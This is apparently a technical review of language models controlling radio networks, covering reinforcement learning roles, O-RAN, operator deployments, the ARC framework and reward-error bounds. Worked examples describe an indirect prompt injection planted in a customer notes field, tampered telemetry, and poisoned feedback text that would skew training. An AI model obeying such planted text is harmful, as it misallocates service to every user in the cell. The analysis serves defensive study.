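# Prompt injection, hallucination and adversarial input when language models control wireless networks

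## How language models came into radio control, and three ways they fail

Software in a mobile network divides a fixed amount of radio spectrum among users many times a second. To make this software learn from experience, researchers first used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. They have since begun to add large language models, the text-trained systems behind chat assistants, because these can process text that a numerical controller cannot, such as an operator's written goals, equipment manuals and error logs.

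A language model that controls a radio network can fail in three ways. It may follow an instruction that an attacker put in a log (prompt injection). It may issue an allocation that nothing in the network's state supports, even without an attacker (hallucination). Or an attacker may slightly alter a few measurements, causing the model to make a wrong decision (adversarial perturbation). A person can ignore a bad answer in a chat window, but a radio controller applies it as a setting, which changes the service of everyone in the cell.

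### What a radio controller decides, and how quickly

The smallest unit of spectrum and time that a base station assigns is the physical resource block, or PRB. A phone with more PRBs can move more data, but leaves fewer for other phones. The network must also set transmit power. Higher power helps reach users at the edge of the cell, but uses more energy and causes more interference in neighbouring cells. Operators also divide the network into slices, each of which reserves a share of the network for one class of traffic and has its own service targets. For example, factory robots can get short delays while video, which needs to move more data, waits slightly longer.

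Much of the research on learned control uses O-RAN, an open architecture for the radio part of a mobile network, in which software from different suppliers can control base stations. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how O-RAN splits the base station into a radio unit at the antenna site, a distributed unit for the faster processing and a central unit for managing connections. Two radio access network (RAN) Intelligent Controllers, or RICs, sit above these units. The near-real-time RIC works in loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second and hosts control applications called xApps. The non-real-time RIC takes more than a second per loop, has data on the whole network and its history, and hosts applications called rApps. The base station sends measurements to the xApps and receives control actions from them over the same interface. The rApps send policies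 and background information to the near-real-time RIC over a separate interface.

The xApps exchange telemetry (the measurements, counters and logs that the network reports) through a common store called the shared data layer. One xApp might leave a congestion forecast there for a second xApp, perhaps from another supplier, to act on. This is convenient, but an xApp that uses another's output has little information about how it was produced.

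Some decisions must be made faster than either controller can act. For these, researchers have proposed another class of application, the dApp, which would run beside the distributed and central units in loops of under 10 milliseconds. The scheduler that allocates individual PRBs has only microseconds to milliseconds. Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, concede that a language model often needs hundreds of milliseconds to produce an answer, even after engineers have compressed it. A model that takes 300 milliseconds, for example, misses thirty of the shortest near-real-time loops before it replies. A one-second loop has time for one such call, perhaps three, but hardly for a group of models that criticise one another's drafts.

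Gajjar and Shah are arguing for language models in the controllers, so their concession carries some weight. They propose dividing the work by speed. A large model in the non-real-time RIC would interpret goals and write policies, and a small, heavily compressed one in the near-real-time RIC would adjust the existing reinforcement learning agents, which would keep scheduling at millisecond speed. This solves the delay but does little for safety, because the small model rewrites the reward and operating limits of the agent below it, and a bad rewrite governs every fast decision until the next one. *Optimization-as-a-Service via Multi-Agent Large Language Model for Radio Access Networks* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2026) handles the delay differently. Its language-model agents set up the PRB allocation problem and choose an objective for current conditions, and a lightweight student model learns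 to predict in one pass the refined objective that the agents would otherwise reach by repeated reflection.

The amount of text a model has to read matters as well as its speed. Gajjar and Shah ran a language-model agent on AI5GTest, a suite that checks O-RAN logs against official test cases. When they pasted all the logs and telemetry into the prompt, the agent produced no valid result. A general-purpose retrieval protocol restored accuracy but used more than 1.6 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and a protocol designed for telecom data cut that by about 81%. The test didn't involve a live controller, but any controller that reads logs before acting will face the same token demands.

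### Reinforcement learning, and where the language model joins it

Take a cell with 100 PRBs to divide between a robot slice and a video slice. A reinforcement learning agent first observes the **state**: how much data waits in each queue, how good the radio channels are, how the PRBs are divided now. It then picks an **action**, which here means leaving the division alone or moving 10 PRBs from one slice to the other. Afterwards it receives a **reward**, for instance one point for each slice that met its service target. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the **return**, which Cai, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks*, write as a discounted sum of all later rewards:

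G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

The **discount factor** γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Suppose robot traffic is about to rise. If the agent leaves the division alone, both slices meet their targets now but the robot slice misses its target in each of the next two steps, for rewards of 2, 1 and 1. If the agent moves 10 PRBs to the robot slice now, the video slice misses its target in this step and both slices meet theirs in the next two, for rewards of 1, 2 and 2. Assume the rewards are the same after that. With γ at 0.9, leaving the division alone is worth 2 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 3.71 and moving the PRBs is worth 1 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 4.42, so the better policy moves them. With γ at 0.5, the values are 2.75 and 2.5, so the better policy leaves the division alone.

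An engineer chooses the numbers the agent learns from. The reward above doesn't include energy, so the trained policy may waste it. Cai and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of reinforcement learning in wireless networks, because a badly balanced reward leads the agent to improve one measure at the expense of the rest. Small changes in the task often mean retraining from scratch, and trial and error on a working network costs money and can interrupt service. The agent also takes in only numbers, while operators tend to state their goals in sentences. Interest in language models comes from results such as those of one simulation the tutorial describes, in which a language model turned requests such as "optimize throughput by 10%" into numerical targets for a hierarchy of reinforcement learning agents, and throughput was 12.02% higher than with a conventional hierarchy.

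Cai and colleagues sort the uses of a language model in this loop into four roles. As a **state perceiver**, the model turns raw observations or text into something the agent can use. Their O-RAN slicing example uses two language models in sequence. The first, trained on O-RAN control logs and slicing policies, writes a prompt that describes the context. The second, a copy of the older model GPT-2 with fixed weights, converts that prompt into a list of numbers that replaces the raw observations. The tutorial reports about 12.5% more cumulative reward in experiments than a set of agents using soft actor-critic, a standard method. But the agent no longer receives the measurements themselves, so it cannot detect when the description of them is wrong.

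A **reward designer** writes or supplies the reward. Here the tutorial has a case study of its own, a simulated drone that collects data from sensors on the ground and has to save energy. The researchers ask the language model several times for a reward function in program code, and keep only candidates that return a single number, fit the task's goal and follow a fixed format. They then rank the survivors by smoothness, using the Lipschitz constant

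L = sup |R(s₁) − R(s₂)| / |s₁ − s₂|,

the steepest change in reward R between any two different states s₁ and s₂. The candidate with the lowest L wins, because a smooth reward makes for steadier training. The language model's reward added a term for how close the drone stays to the middle of the sensors, and the better of two learning algorithms used up to 6.8% less energy with it than with the hand-written reward.

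Smoothness cannot show that a reward is the right one, though, because a reward that is the same everywhere has an L of zero and teaches the agent nothing. Someone still has to check that the code fits the task's goal, which the tutorial states as a requirement without giving a procedure. Another reason to doubt the ranking is that its sample data come from the language model itself. If an error is missed at this stage, it gets trained into the agent and stays there after the language model is no longer involved.

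As a **decision-maker**, the model picks the action itself or guides the agent that does. In one scheme for emergency sensing, a drone sends its readings to a language model on a nearby server, which decides the order in which to collect data from the sensors. The outcome of each decision is added to the prompt, so the system adapts without retraining. Cai and colleagues report up to 56% less packet loss than with methods based only on channel conditions, and add that the study itself noted the scheme's exposure to manipulated prompts. The language model also makes the decisions in LLM-xApp, a slicing controller. In ARC, an orchestrator for satellite, air and ground networks, the language model plans and a reinforcement learning agent handles the allocation.

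The **generator** supplies the rest of the loop with synthetic training data, a simulated environment, or an explanation of why an agent acted as it did. In connected-vehicle networks, for example, two radios can derive a secret key by repeatedly measuring the channel between them. Measuring is slow, so the radios skip some probes and a language model fills in the missing values. In experiments, the two sides' keys agreed at an average rate of 0.978 with only half the probes made. The model is meant to produce values that nobody measured, so whether they are good estimates or hallucinations depends on how well the real measurements support them.

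Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model (LLM)-enabled Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Network Optimization*, also count four roles but divide them differently: feature extractor, reward designer, policy interpreter and decision-maker, with simulation under the interpreter. The labels matter less than whether the model's output reaches the network directly, as in the sensing scheme, or first passes through an agent that somebody has trained and can test.

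### The three failures on one prompt

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make the model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its operator's. It is indirect when the text arrives inside data that the model reads, such as a log. A hallucination is a factual claim or decision in a model's output that neither the model's input nor the network's state supports. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to numerical input, computed to make a model give a wrong output.

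Suppose a language model now divides the 100 PRBs in the earlier example cell. The prompt begins with the operator's instruction to share the PRBs between robots and video, and never to give the robots fewer than 40. Below that, the controller pastes the latest measurements and a free-text notes field that each slice's customer can fill in. Suppose also that the right split is 55 for the robots and 45 for video if nobody has manipulated the data.

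Now the video customer attempts an indirect prompt injection by writing in the notes field that the operator has changed the rules and video must have 90 PRBs, and the model complies.

A model can hallucinate without anyone tampering with the system. It might return 70 and 50, an error that simple arithmetic would catch because they add up to 120. It might also return 80 and 20 and explain that robot traffic has doubled, although the measurements it was given show no change. This second answer breaks no rule, so only a comparison with the telemetry exposes it.

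In the last case, the attacker controls some of the robots' reports and has worked out that the model changes its decision when the average delay drops from 12.0 to 11.6 milliseconds. The attacker alters those reports to lower the average to 11.6. The model then gives the robots 42 PRBs, which is above the minimum but too few to meet their target.

| Failure | Is there an attacker? | Text or numbers? | Where is the fault? | Robots / video |
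|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | Text | Input | 10 / 90 |
| Hallucination | No | Either; the input is sound | Output | 80 / 20 |
| Adversarial perturbation | Yes | Numbers | Input | 42 / 58 |

A check that enforces the operator's minimum would stop the injected allocation but let the other two through. It would have missed the injected one too if the attacker had used the notes field to ask for 60 PRBs instead of 90. A limit on outputs is therefore worth having, but it doesn't show why an allocation is wrong, and a wrong allocation within the limits looks much the same whichever failure produced it.

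The boundaries between these definitions are not sharp. Measurements reach a language model as digits in a prompt, so the distinction between text and numbers depends on whether the attacker changed an instruction or a value. A perturbation must be both small and computed. A telemetry record that reports an idle slice as full is false data, but the change is too large to be a perturbation, and ordinary measurement noise is small but not designed by anyone.

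Cai and colleagues discuss security in one paragraph of their tutorial, among their directions for future research. They warn that prompt injection, hallucination and adversarial manipulation could cause "catastrophic misallocations or service disruptions". They propose robust prompt designs and adversarial defences against misleading input, and consistency checks to catch hallucinated responses while the agent is running, but they test none of these. Earlier in the tutorial, they recommend fixed output formats, repeated sampling and stability checks against hallucination. Their satellite case study also includes a validator that forces the language model's suggestions into permitted ranges and restores the last stable configuration if performance drops. The case study's results cover rewards and training speed, so they don't show whether the validator would stop someone deliberately trying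 to bypass it.

### Language models in commercial networks

Operators report that language models already change settings in live commercial radio networks. The clearest case is Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, which runs on Google's Gemini models. Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) describes three agents. The first scans online directories and social media for public events in Germany and estimates their size. The second checks whether the nearby antennas can cope, and the third carries out the remedy, such as reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations.

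Deutsche Telekom (2026) claims that the system triggered more than 100 remedial actions on its own at Christmas markets in its first month, and that it cut the time needed to manage a major event from hours to around a minute. During the February carnival, the system checked 611 mobile sites in advance and adjusted the five that reached peak load. The company was also extending it to the Czech Republic and Croatia. The operator reported all these figures without an independent evaluation. A minute is at the slow end of the non-real-time range for radio control, far slower than the scheduler that assigns individual PRBs.

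The first stage matters most for security, because anyone can post on social media. A post could contain a hidden instruction, which would be a clear case of indirect injection, or it could invent a street festival, which would be false data with no instruction in it. Deutsche Telekom says the agent automatically verifies what it gathers, but the company does not explain how.

The South Korean operator LG Uplus runs its network automation on a platform built around EXAONE, a language model from LG's research arm. RCR Wireless News' *LG Uplus advances autonomous network with AI agents* (2026), which relies on the company and local press, reports that the platform adjusts base-station settings before large concerts. The article credits the system with a 70% fall in mobile complaints, but it does not make the key distinction between the language model's role and that of older forecasting software.

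In other deployments, the model advises engineers or is still being tested. O2 Telefónica's assistant in Germany suggests diagnostic steps and remedies to engineers, according to RCR Wireless News' *O2 Telefónica develops AI assistant for network operations* (2026). The Brazilian operator Vivo is testing a service sold by Ericsson that takes plain-language instructions and connects to the non-real-time RIC, according to TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*. Deutsche Telekom had tested MINDR, a successor to RAN Guardian that covers the whole network, and planned to deploy it later in 2026, according to TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026). *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the company intends to keep human approval for critical changes even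 as it automates more. NVIDIA sells the tools for such systems and has no reason to play down progress, but its *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* still puts typical network automation at Level 2 to 3 on the scale of the industry body TM Forum, below the Levels 4 and 5 that it associates with autonomous agents.

None of this coverage describes a language model assigning PRBs in the fast loops of a commercial network. The operators' announcements, trade press and research surveys consulted also document no case of a prompt injection, hallucination or adversarial perturbation disturbing a live radio network. However, this was a modest set of sources, and incident records were not searched.

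The surveys give some reason to expect no public reports of incidents, whether or not they have happened. Gaba, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems*, extrapolate from attacks on other kinds of AI agent where direct evidence from sixth-generation networks is limited, and they do not present the resulting chains of failure as established in deployed systems. Bose and Adyapak (2026), both at Ericsson, call the industry's security practice for language models immature in *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models in Telecom*, and note that telecom companies may be reluctant to share breach reports for fear of harming their reputation. An operator whose agent misallocated a cell for ten minutes because of a planted sentence would have little incentive to report it, and might well have logged it as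 congestion.

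## A language model planning above reinforcement learning agents

There are no public incidents to study, so the evidence about these failures comes from experiments. One design tested this way is ARC (Autonomous Reinforcement Coordination), in which a language model plans and reinforcement learning agents carry out the plan. Shokrnezhad and Taleb (2025), in *An Autonomous Network Orchestration Framework Integrating Large Language Models*, chose this division because they considered hallucination more likely when a language model makes every allocation itself. They tested ARC only in a small simulation. The design is still worth examining because a language model also rates the service each user received, and the agents learn from those ratings.

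### How ARC divides the work

Each node in ARC's network, whether on the ground, in the air or in orbit, can run software as well as forward traffic. When a user requests a service, the system must choose a node to run it, reserve computing capacity and storage there, and find a path for the data. Over air and satellite links, it must also choose a channel and a transmit power. The best choice for one user depends on what the others receive, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of users and resources.

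The language model receives the recent state of the network and the operator's current objective, and returns only an ordered list of users to serve. The agents then work down the list. Each agent makes one kind of decision for every user, such as where to run the software. Before an agent decides, the system removes the options that are infeasible for that user, and it updates the state after each allocation.

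The order matters because each user takes the best of what is left. Suppose two users compete for nodes A and B, each of which can serve only one user. User 1 would earn a reward of 10 on A and 9 on B, and user 2 would earn 8 on A and 0 on B. If user 1 goes first, it takes A and leaves B to user 2, for a total of 10. If user 2 goes first, it takes A and leaves B to user 1, for a total of 17.

Shokrnezhad and Taleb argue that a best order always exists, which is true in simple cases like this one. In the best allocation, at least one user must have its favourite node, since otherwise some users could trade nodes and all gain. That user can go first, and the same reasoning applies to the rest. But the paper's method for building the order, which ranks users by their reward in the best allocation, fails here. It puts user 1 first because its reward is 9 against 8, and the total falls to 10.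 The language model has no method to follow in any case and has to infer a good order from examples.

A **retrieval-augmented generator** supplies those examples by looking up stored records that resemble the current situation and adding them to the prompt. One store holds fixed information: descriptions of the services, the kinds of action available, and three possible objectives (low cost, high quality or an even load). When an operator types a command, a language model expands it, and the system converts the result into a list of numbers and activates the objective whose list is most similar. The published design sets no minimum similarity, so a command that fits none of the objectives would apparently still activate one.

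The other store holds the network's recent history and the worked examples. Each example contains a past situation, the order of users and actions that followed, and the rewards. Shokrnezhad and Taleb initially fill the store with solutions from mathematical solvers, along with random and greedy choices, and the system adds its own experience after every time slot. The prompt includes both high-reward and low-reward examples to give the language model patterns to copy or avoid. The researchers expect this to reduce hallucination and let the model adapt without retraining.

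The agents do retrain, using batches of data drawn from a **replay buffer**, a store of past decisions and the rewards that followed. If the buffer held only the latest decisions, the agents would forget how to handle conditions they had not met recently. ARC therefore compares each new entry with the existing ones and favours entries that add variety.

### What the simulation measured

Shokrnezhad and Taleb simulated 10 nodes, each with links to its three nearest neighbours. Half of the nodes were in the air or in space and moved in a fixed pattern. Ten users each requested a service made up of a single piece of software. The language model was LLaMA 3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, used without fine-tuning (further training on the task). The objective was low cost. An agent's reward was the average cost of a resource divided by the cost of what it allocated, so an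 allocation at half the average cost earned 2.

The researchers then ran two ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to find out what that part contributes. One removed the reward feedback, so the retrieval step chose examples by similarity alone and the agents learned nothing after their initial training. When the researchers swapped the fast links with the slow ones at iteration 30,000, the full system recovered but the version without rewards did not.

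This supports the claim that feedback helps ARC adapt. But removing the rewards disabled two mechanisms at once, so the result doesn't show how much better examples and continued training each contributed. It is also not clear why a change in delay should have made the old allocations bad, since cost in the simulation equals link capacity and service quality depends on image size.

The other ablation removed the agents and let the language model make the allocations. Costs were higher and fluctuated more. The size of the increase is hard to establish because Shokrnezhad and Taleb plot the results as curves and give no values in the text. They describe the full system's costs as near-optimal. Cai and colleagues later put the full system's costs within 5% of the optimum in stable conditions, but that figure does not appear in the original paper's text.

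Shokrnezhad and Taleb attribute the fluctuations to "LLM instability", while Cai and colleagues attribute them to hallucination. A cost curve can't establish hallucination, because it doesn't show whether the network's state supported each allocation. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce several valid allocations with different costs. Costs can also vary because the examples in the prompt change over time and the nodes move. The paper doesn't report how many allocations named a node missing from the prompt's network state or exceeded a node's capacity, a count that would have identified hallucinations. It also doesn't report repeating an identical prompt, which would have shown how much of the variation was random.

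The paper also does not make clear whether infeasible options were removed for the language model when it allocated directly, as they were for the agents. If they were not, part of the agents' advantage came from that filter. The ablation therefore shows that a small model from 2024, without fine-tuning, allocated less well and less steadily than trained agents on one simulated network, which is weak evidence about larger or newer models.

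ARC's speed is also uncertain. Shokrnezhad and Taleb argue that specialised agents make real-time decisions feasible, but they report no decision times. Claims about speed in this field often lack matching measurements. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 139 families of papers on systems that interpret requests and make network decisions. In 50 of them, the researchers claimed that their system fits a control loop or time budget, but only 4 of those 50 supported the claim with a matching measurement. All 4 combined the interpreting step with ordinary computation by rules, solvers or verifiers.

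### When the language model allocates directly

Other simulations show that language models can allocate well by themselves, at least on small problems. Lee and Park (2024), in *LLM-Empowered Resource Allocation in Wireless Communications Systems*, simulated two transmitters that share a channel, each sending to its own receiver. The spectral efficiency of the first pair, the data rate it achieves per unit of bandwidth, is

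SE₁ = log₂(1 + h₁₁P₁ / (N₀W + h₂₁P₂)).

Here P₁ and P₂ are the two transmit powers, h₁₁ is the strength of the channel from transmitter 1 to its own receiver, h₂₁ is the strength of the interfering channel from transmitter 2, and N₀W is the noise. Energy efficiency is SE₁ divided by the power transmitter 1 uses, which is P₁ plus a constant for its circuits. The researchers sum the results for both pairs.

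The prompt lists sets of channel strengths, scaled to whole numbers, with the best pair of powers for each, and contains none of this mathematics. It ends with a new set of strengths, and the language model fills in the powers. The best model with 7 billion parameters reached 96% of the optimal energy efficiency and 94.8% of the optimal spectral efficiency. The spectral efficiency result was only 3% above that of a simple rule that runs one transmitter at full power and turns the other off. Someone must also solve many instances of the problem beforehand to produce the examples that the model imitates.

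A larger model, LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters, formatted its answers less reliably. When the prompt contained more than 100 examples, it began to use a different format, and the program could no longer extract an allocation. The program then sets both powers to zero, so neither link transmits. To remedy this, Lee and Park also calculate the simple rule's allocation and use whichever of the two scores higher. This raised energy efficiency by about 2–10% and spectral efficiency by 5–10%. The remedy works because the program can calculate an allocation's score before using it.

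*Adaptive Resource Allocation Optimization Using Large Language Models in Dynamic Wireless Environments* (Noh, Shim and Yang, 2025) uses such a score throughout. Its system, LLM-RAO, assigns between 10 and 50 simulated Wi-Fi users to blocks of a 20 MHz channel. Some blocks can carry several users at once and others only one, and one scenario requires a minimum data rate for each user. GPT-3.5 Turbo proposes an assignment, and an ordinary program calculates its score and lists any broken constraints. The score and the list are added to the prompt, and the language model tries again until it stops improving or runs out of attempts.

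Noh and colleagues expect hallucinations, such as an assignment to user 32 when there are only 20 users. They put the permitted range in the prompt to make this less likely, and the scoring program can reject an assignment that breaks the constraints. They report that LLM-RAO performed up to 40% better than a deep reinforcement learning agent trained for the same scenario, and up to 80% better than a round-robin rule. They also ran a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly varying and recombining its best candidates, for several days to get an approximate upper bound on performance. LLM-RAO performed comparably to it, which supports a claim that its assignments are near-optimal.

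The paper's largest figure, up to 2.9 times the performance of reinforcement learning, comes from a test in which conditions kept changing. The reinforcement learning agents had trained on one scenario and were not retrained, while the language model received a new prompt each time. The researchers defend this comparison by saying that retraining takes too long in practice. But speed is also a problem for their own system, because each transmission in the simulation lasts 4.848 milliseconds, far less than a call to a language model usually takes. The repeated calls would have to finish in advance, using channel measurements that might be out of date by the time the allocation took effect.

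Sohaib, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Based Optimization for Wireless Communication*, classify direct generation of a solution and closed-loop optimization with an external verifier as separate architectures. This distinction helps explain why these results are better than ARC's. When ARC's language model allocated directly, it handled ten users on a moving network, and the ARC paper describes no program that scored its proposals before they took effect. Lee and Park's models produced two numbers at a time, and LLM-RAO could discard a bad proposal. A language model that allocates directly can therefore perform well, but the good results come from narrow tasks where a program can calculate a score.

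### One wrong verdict inside ARC

ARC is designed to handle services for which no such score exists. The quality of a holographic meeting, for example, depends partly on lip synchronisation and natural movement, which ordinary network counters don't measure. ARC therefore uses a language model to compare each user's feedback with the stored quality requirement. If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, the system treats the service as adequate. Otherwise, every action taken for that user receives zero reward.

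Suppose a user has good service but describes it in an odd way, and the score falls just below the threshold. The system first deletes the user's resources from the state record and marks the user as waiting, then prompts the language model to find a place for someone who already had one. If the original allocation cost half the average, its reward also drops from 2 to 0. The choice of node and the choice of path both receive the zero, even though both were good.

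The error then enters the stored examples, because the system saves the order of users with a total reward that is too low. The system uses low-reward examples to show the language model what to avoid. One false zero among ten users may not lower the total enough to make the order one of these examples, but several in the same time slot could lead the system to present a good order as one to avoid.

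Finally, the zero enters the replay buffer, and the agents train on it. The buffer favours entries that differ from those it already holds, and a sound allocation that uses few resources but has a reward of zero is unusual. ARC may therefore keep the false entry longer than an ordinary one, although nobody has tested this. Since each agent makes the same kind of decision for every user, one user's false verdict can also affect how the agents treat the others.

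The opposite error, approving poor service, may be worse because the user stays on a bad allocation and the agents receive a reward for it. When the objective is low cost, the lowest-cost allocations that the language model approves receive the highest reward. Training would then push the agents towards low-cost allocations that the language model wrongly approves.

The simulation hardly tested any of this. Its only quality requirement was an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, which a program could check by comparing two pairs of numbers. Shokrnezhad and Taleb give no error rate for the verdicts and describe no comparison between a user's feedback and measured data.

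A user could exploit the system through the feedback text, although this is inferred from the design and not from any experiment. A user who complained about every cheap link and praised every expensive one would teach the agents that cheap links fail. Such complaints would be false data, whereas text instructing the language model to return a low score would be an indirect prompt injection. In both cases, the same zero would enter the state record, the examples and the training data.

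### How much a wrong reward can cost

A short calculation limits the damage that wrong rewards can do. Suppose the true reward and the wrong reward never differ by more than e. Take any fixed policy, and let V be its expected return under the true reward and V′ its expected return under the wrong one. The two differ by at most e in the present step, γe in the next step and γ²e in the one after, where γ is the discount factor. The differences add up to

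|V − V′| ≤ e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ).

Training on the wrong reward also changes which policy the agent ends up with. Let π be the best policy for the true reward and π′ the best policy for the wrong one. By the bound above, the true value of π′ is at most e/(1 − γ) below its value under the wrong reward. Under the wrong reward, π′ does at least as well as π. And the value of π under the wrong reward is at most e/(1 − γ) below its true value. Together,

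V(π′) ≥ V′(π′) − e/(1 − γ) ≥ V′(π) − e/(1 − γ) ≥ V(π) − 2e/(1 − γ).

So the agent loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) by learning from the wrong reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.95, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If e is 0.1, a fixed policy's value is wrong by at most 2, and the agent loses at most 4.

The loss can reach that limit. For example, an agent might have to choose permanently between a setting that truly earns 0.6 per step and one that earns 0.4. If the wrong reward understates the better setting by 0.1 and overstates the worse one by 0.1, both appear to earn 0.5, and the agent may pick the worse one. It then loses 0.2 in every step, which adds up to 4.

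*The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) proves a lemma of this kind for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) gives a related bound based on the average difference between two rewards. This bound is more useful when large errors are rare.

ARC's verdicts would produce rare, large errors. A single false verdict removes the whole reward. If e is that large, the worst-case bound gives no protection, because it allows the agent to lose everything. But agents learn from many decisions, so the average matters more. If an allocation is truly worth 1 and the language model wrongly rejects it one time in ten, the allocation's average reward is 0.9 and e is 0.1.

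The harm also depends on which good allocations the language model wrongly rejects. If it rejects the same fraction on every link, all average rewards shrink in proportion and the best policy stays the same, although training becomes noisier. If it rejects 40% on one link and none on another, a true average reward of 1 on the first link falls to 0.6, and the agent learns to prefer the second link even if its reward is only 0.7. Users who complain about only one kind of link would cause this more harmful, uneven rejection.

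The bound also assumes that an agent finds the exact best policy for its reward. Agents rarely do, and any shortfall adds to the loss. The bound further assumes that the wrong reward does not change the network itself, but a false verdict in ARC alters the state record and sends the user back for a new allocation. The bound does not include the resulting harm.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

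Some changes to a reward do not alter the best policy, whatever their size. Engineers often add a bonus to speed up training, because an agent that rarely succeeds has little to learn from, but a careless bonus creates a new goal. For example, an agent that receives 0.5 whenever it shortens a queue can repeatedly let the queue grow and shorten it again to collect the bonus.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the network moves from state s to state s′. Suppose a short queue has a potential of 10, a long queue has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. Shortening the queue adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward. Letting it grow again adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, but this comes one step later, so it counts as −9 and the two changes add up to zero.

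The same cancellation happens along any path. From a starting state s₀, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each positive term cancels against the negative term in the next bracket, and if the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the final term to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on the agent's starting state and not on its actions. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

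Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established this result and traced some well-known faults in shaped rewards to bonuses that lacked this form. They also proved that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless the engineer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this work by describing the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

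This suggests that a language model could help with reward design more safely by writing only the potential Φ and leaving ordinary code to turn it into a bonus. A hallucinated potential might slow training badly, but it would not change which policy is best. A plain bonus for staying close to a particular place, like the one the language model wrote for the drone in Cai and colleagues' case study, could change the best policy. Shaping wouldn't protect against ARC's false verdicts, because they replace the reward instead of adding to it.

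### Testing a reward before relying on it

Language models that write whole rewards can still bring large gains. *From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action* (2026) proposes ALMOND, a language-model agent for satellite networks that critiques its own work. The researchers tested it on a digital twin, a simulation of the network for trying out changes, with 350 satellites and real orbital data. The success rate of handovers near the poles rose from 55% to over 95%, and the time spent designing rewards fell from 48 hours to 4.5. Handover success is a useful measure here because an agent can score well on a bad reward, and handover success does not depend on the reward that the language model wrote.

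An engineer with several candidate rewards needs a way to compare them before training is complete. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies when such comparisons are reliable. Its method, RHyVE, pauses a partly trained agent, makes identical copies of it, and briefly trains each copy on a different candidate reward. The researchers then score all the copies on the same independent measure of success. They repeat the comparison and count the result as informative only if the same reward wins at least 75% of the time and by a clear margin.

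The experiments used simulated robots, so they apply to wireless control by analogy. In the main task, a robot arm had to manipulate a cabinet and rarely succeeded early in training. Wu and colleagues compared three hand-designed rewards at four points in training by copying the agent and training the copies for 50, 100, 200 or 400 updates. At the earliest point, update 500, none of the comparisons was informative. At update 1,000, the 200- and 400-update tests each produced the same winner every time. The researchers conclude that testing a weak agent can't show which reward is best, because the agent seldom reaches the situations in which the rewards differ.

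The detailed results are less consistent than this conclusion suggests. At update 1,500, the tests with 50 and 100 updates favoured one reward and the test with 400 updates favoured another, though all three counted as informative. At update 2,000, none of the three counted as informative. More training therefore does not guarantee a reliable comparison, and a reward that wins consistently may do so because of the length of the test.

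Wu and colleagues also found that the most useful reward can change during training. Agents that began with a reward for gradual progress and soon switched to one closer to the real task had an average peak success score of 0.389, against 0.215 for agents that used the task reward throughout. By the end of training, the averages had fallen to 0.163 and 0.022. Each average covers only eight runs, and the runs varied so much that the difference in peak scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). When the researchers softened the switch with potential-based shaping, using the agent's earlier value estimates as the potential, the final score was only 0.036. Such shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but this evidently did not help agents that were still far from finding it.

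With rewards written by language models, the benefit of switching depended on the set of candidates. The early switch raised the peak score from 0.211 to 0.639 in a minimally filtered set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in a lightly curated one. When the researchers chose a schedule on some runs and tested it on others, they selected the switch for the minimally filtered set and no switch for the curated one. The paper reports the curated set's score in that test as 0.125 in one table and 0.298 in another, so the size of the effect for that set is uncertain.

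Such tests also take computing time. Comparing three rewards at four points with 200 updates each adds 2,400 updates to the training. Wu and colleagues checked whether this extra training alone could explain their gains with the hand-designed rewards. When they gave a comparable amount of extra training to agents that used the task reward throughout, the peak score rose from 0.215 to 0.339, most of the way to the 0.389 achieved by switching rewards, but the final score stayed at 0.019.

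## Letting the model set priorities but not transmit power

ARC's agents keep learning, so a wrong verdict from the language model can remain in their training data. An optimiser that follows fixed equations has no training data to corrupt. Wadayama (2026), in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, places a language model above such an optimiser. The optimiser sets the transmit power of eight radio channels on a scale of milliseconds. Every few seconds, the language model reads a plain-language policy and the current state of the channels. It can change the weight given to each channel and the total power limit, but it cannot set the power of any single channel. Wadayama tested the system only in simulation, with channels that did not interfere with one another.

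### How the optimiser keeps to the power limit

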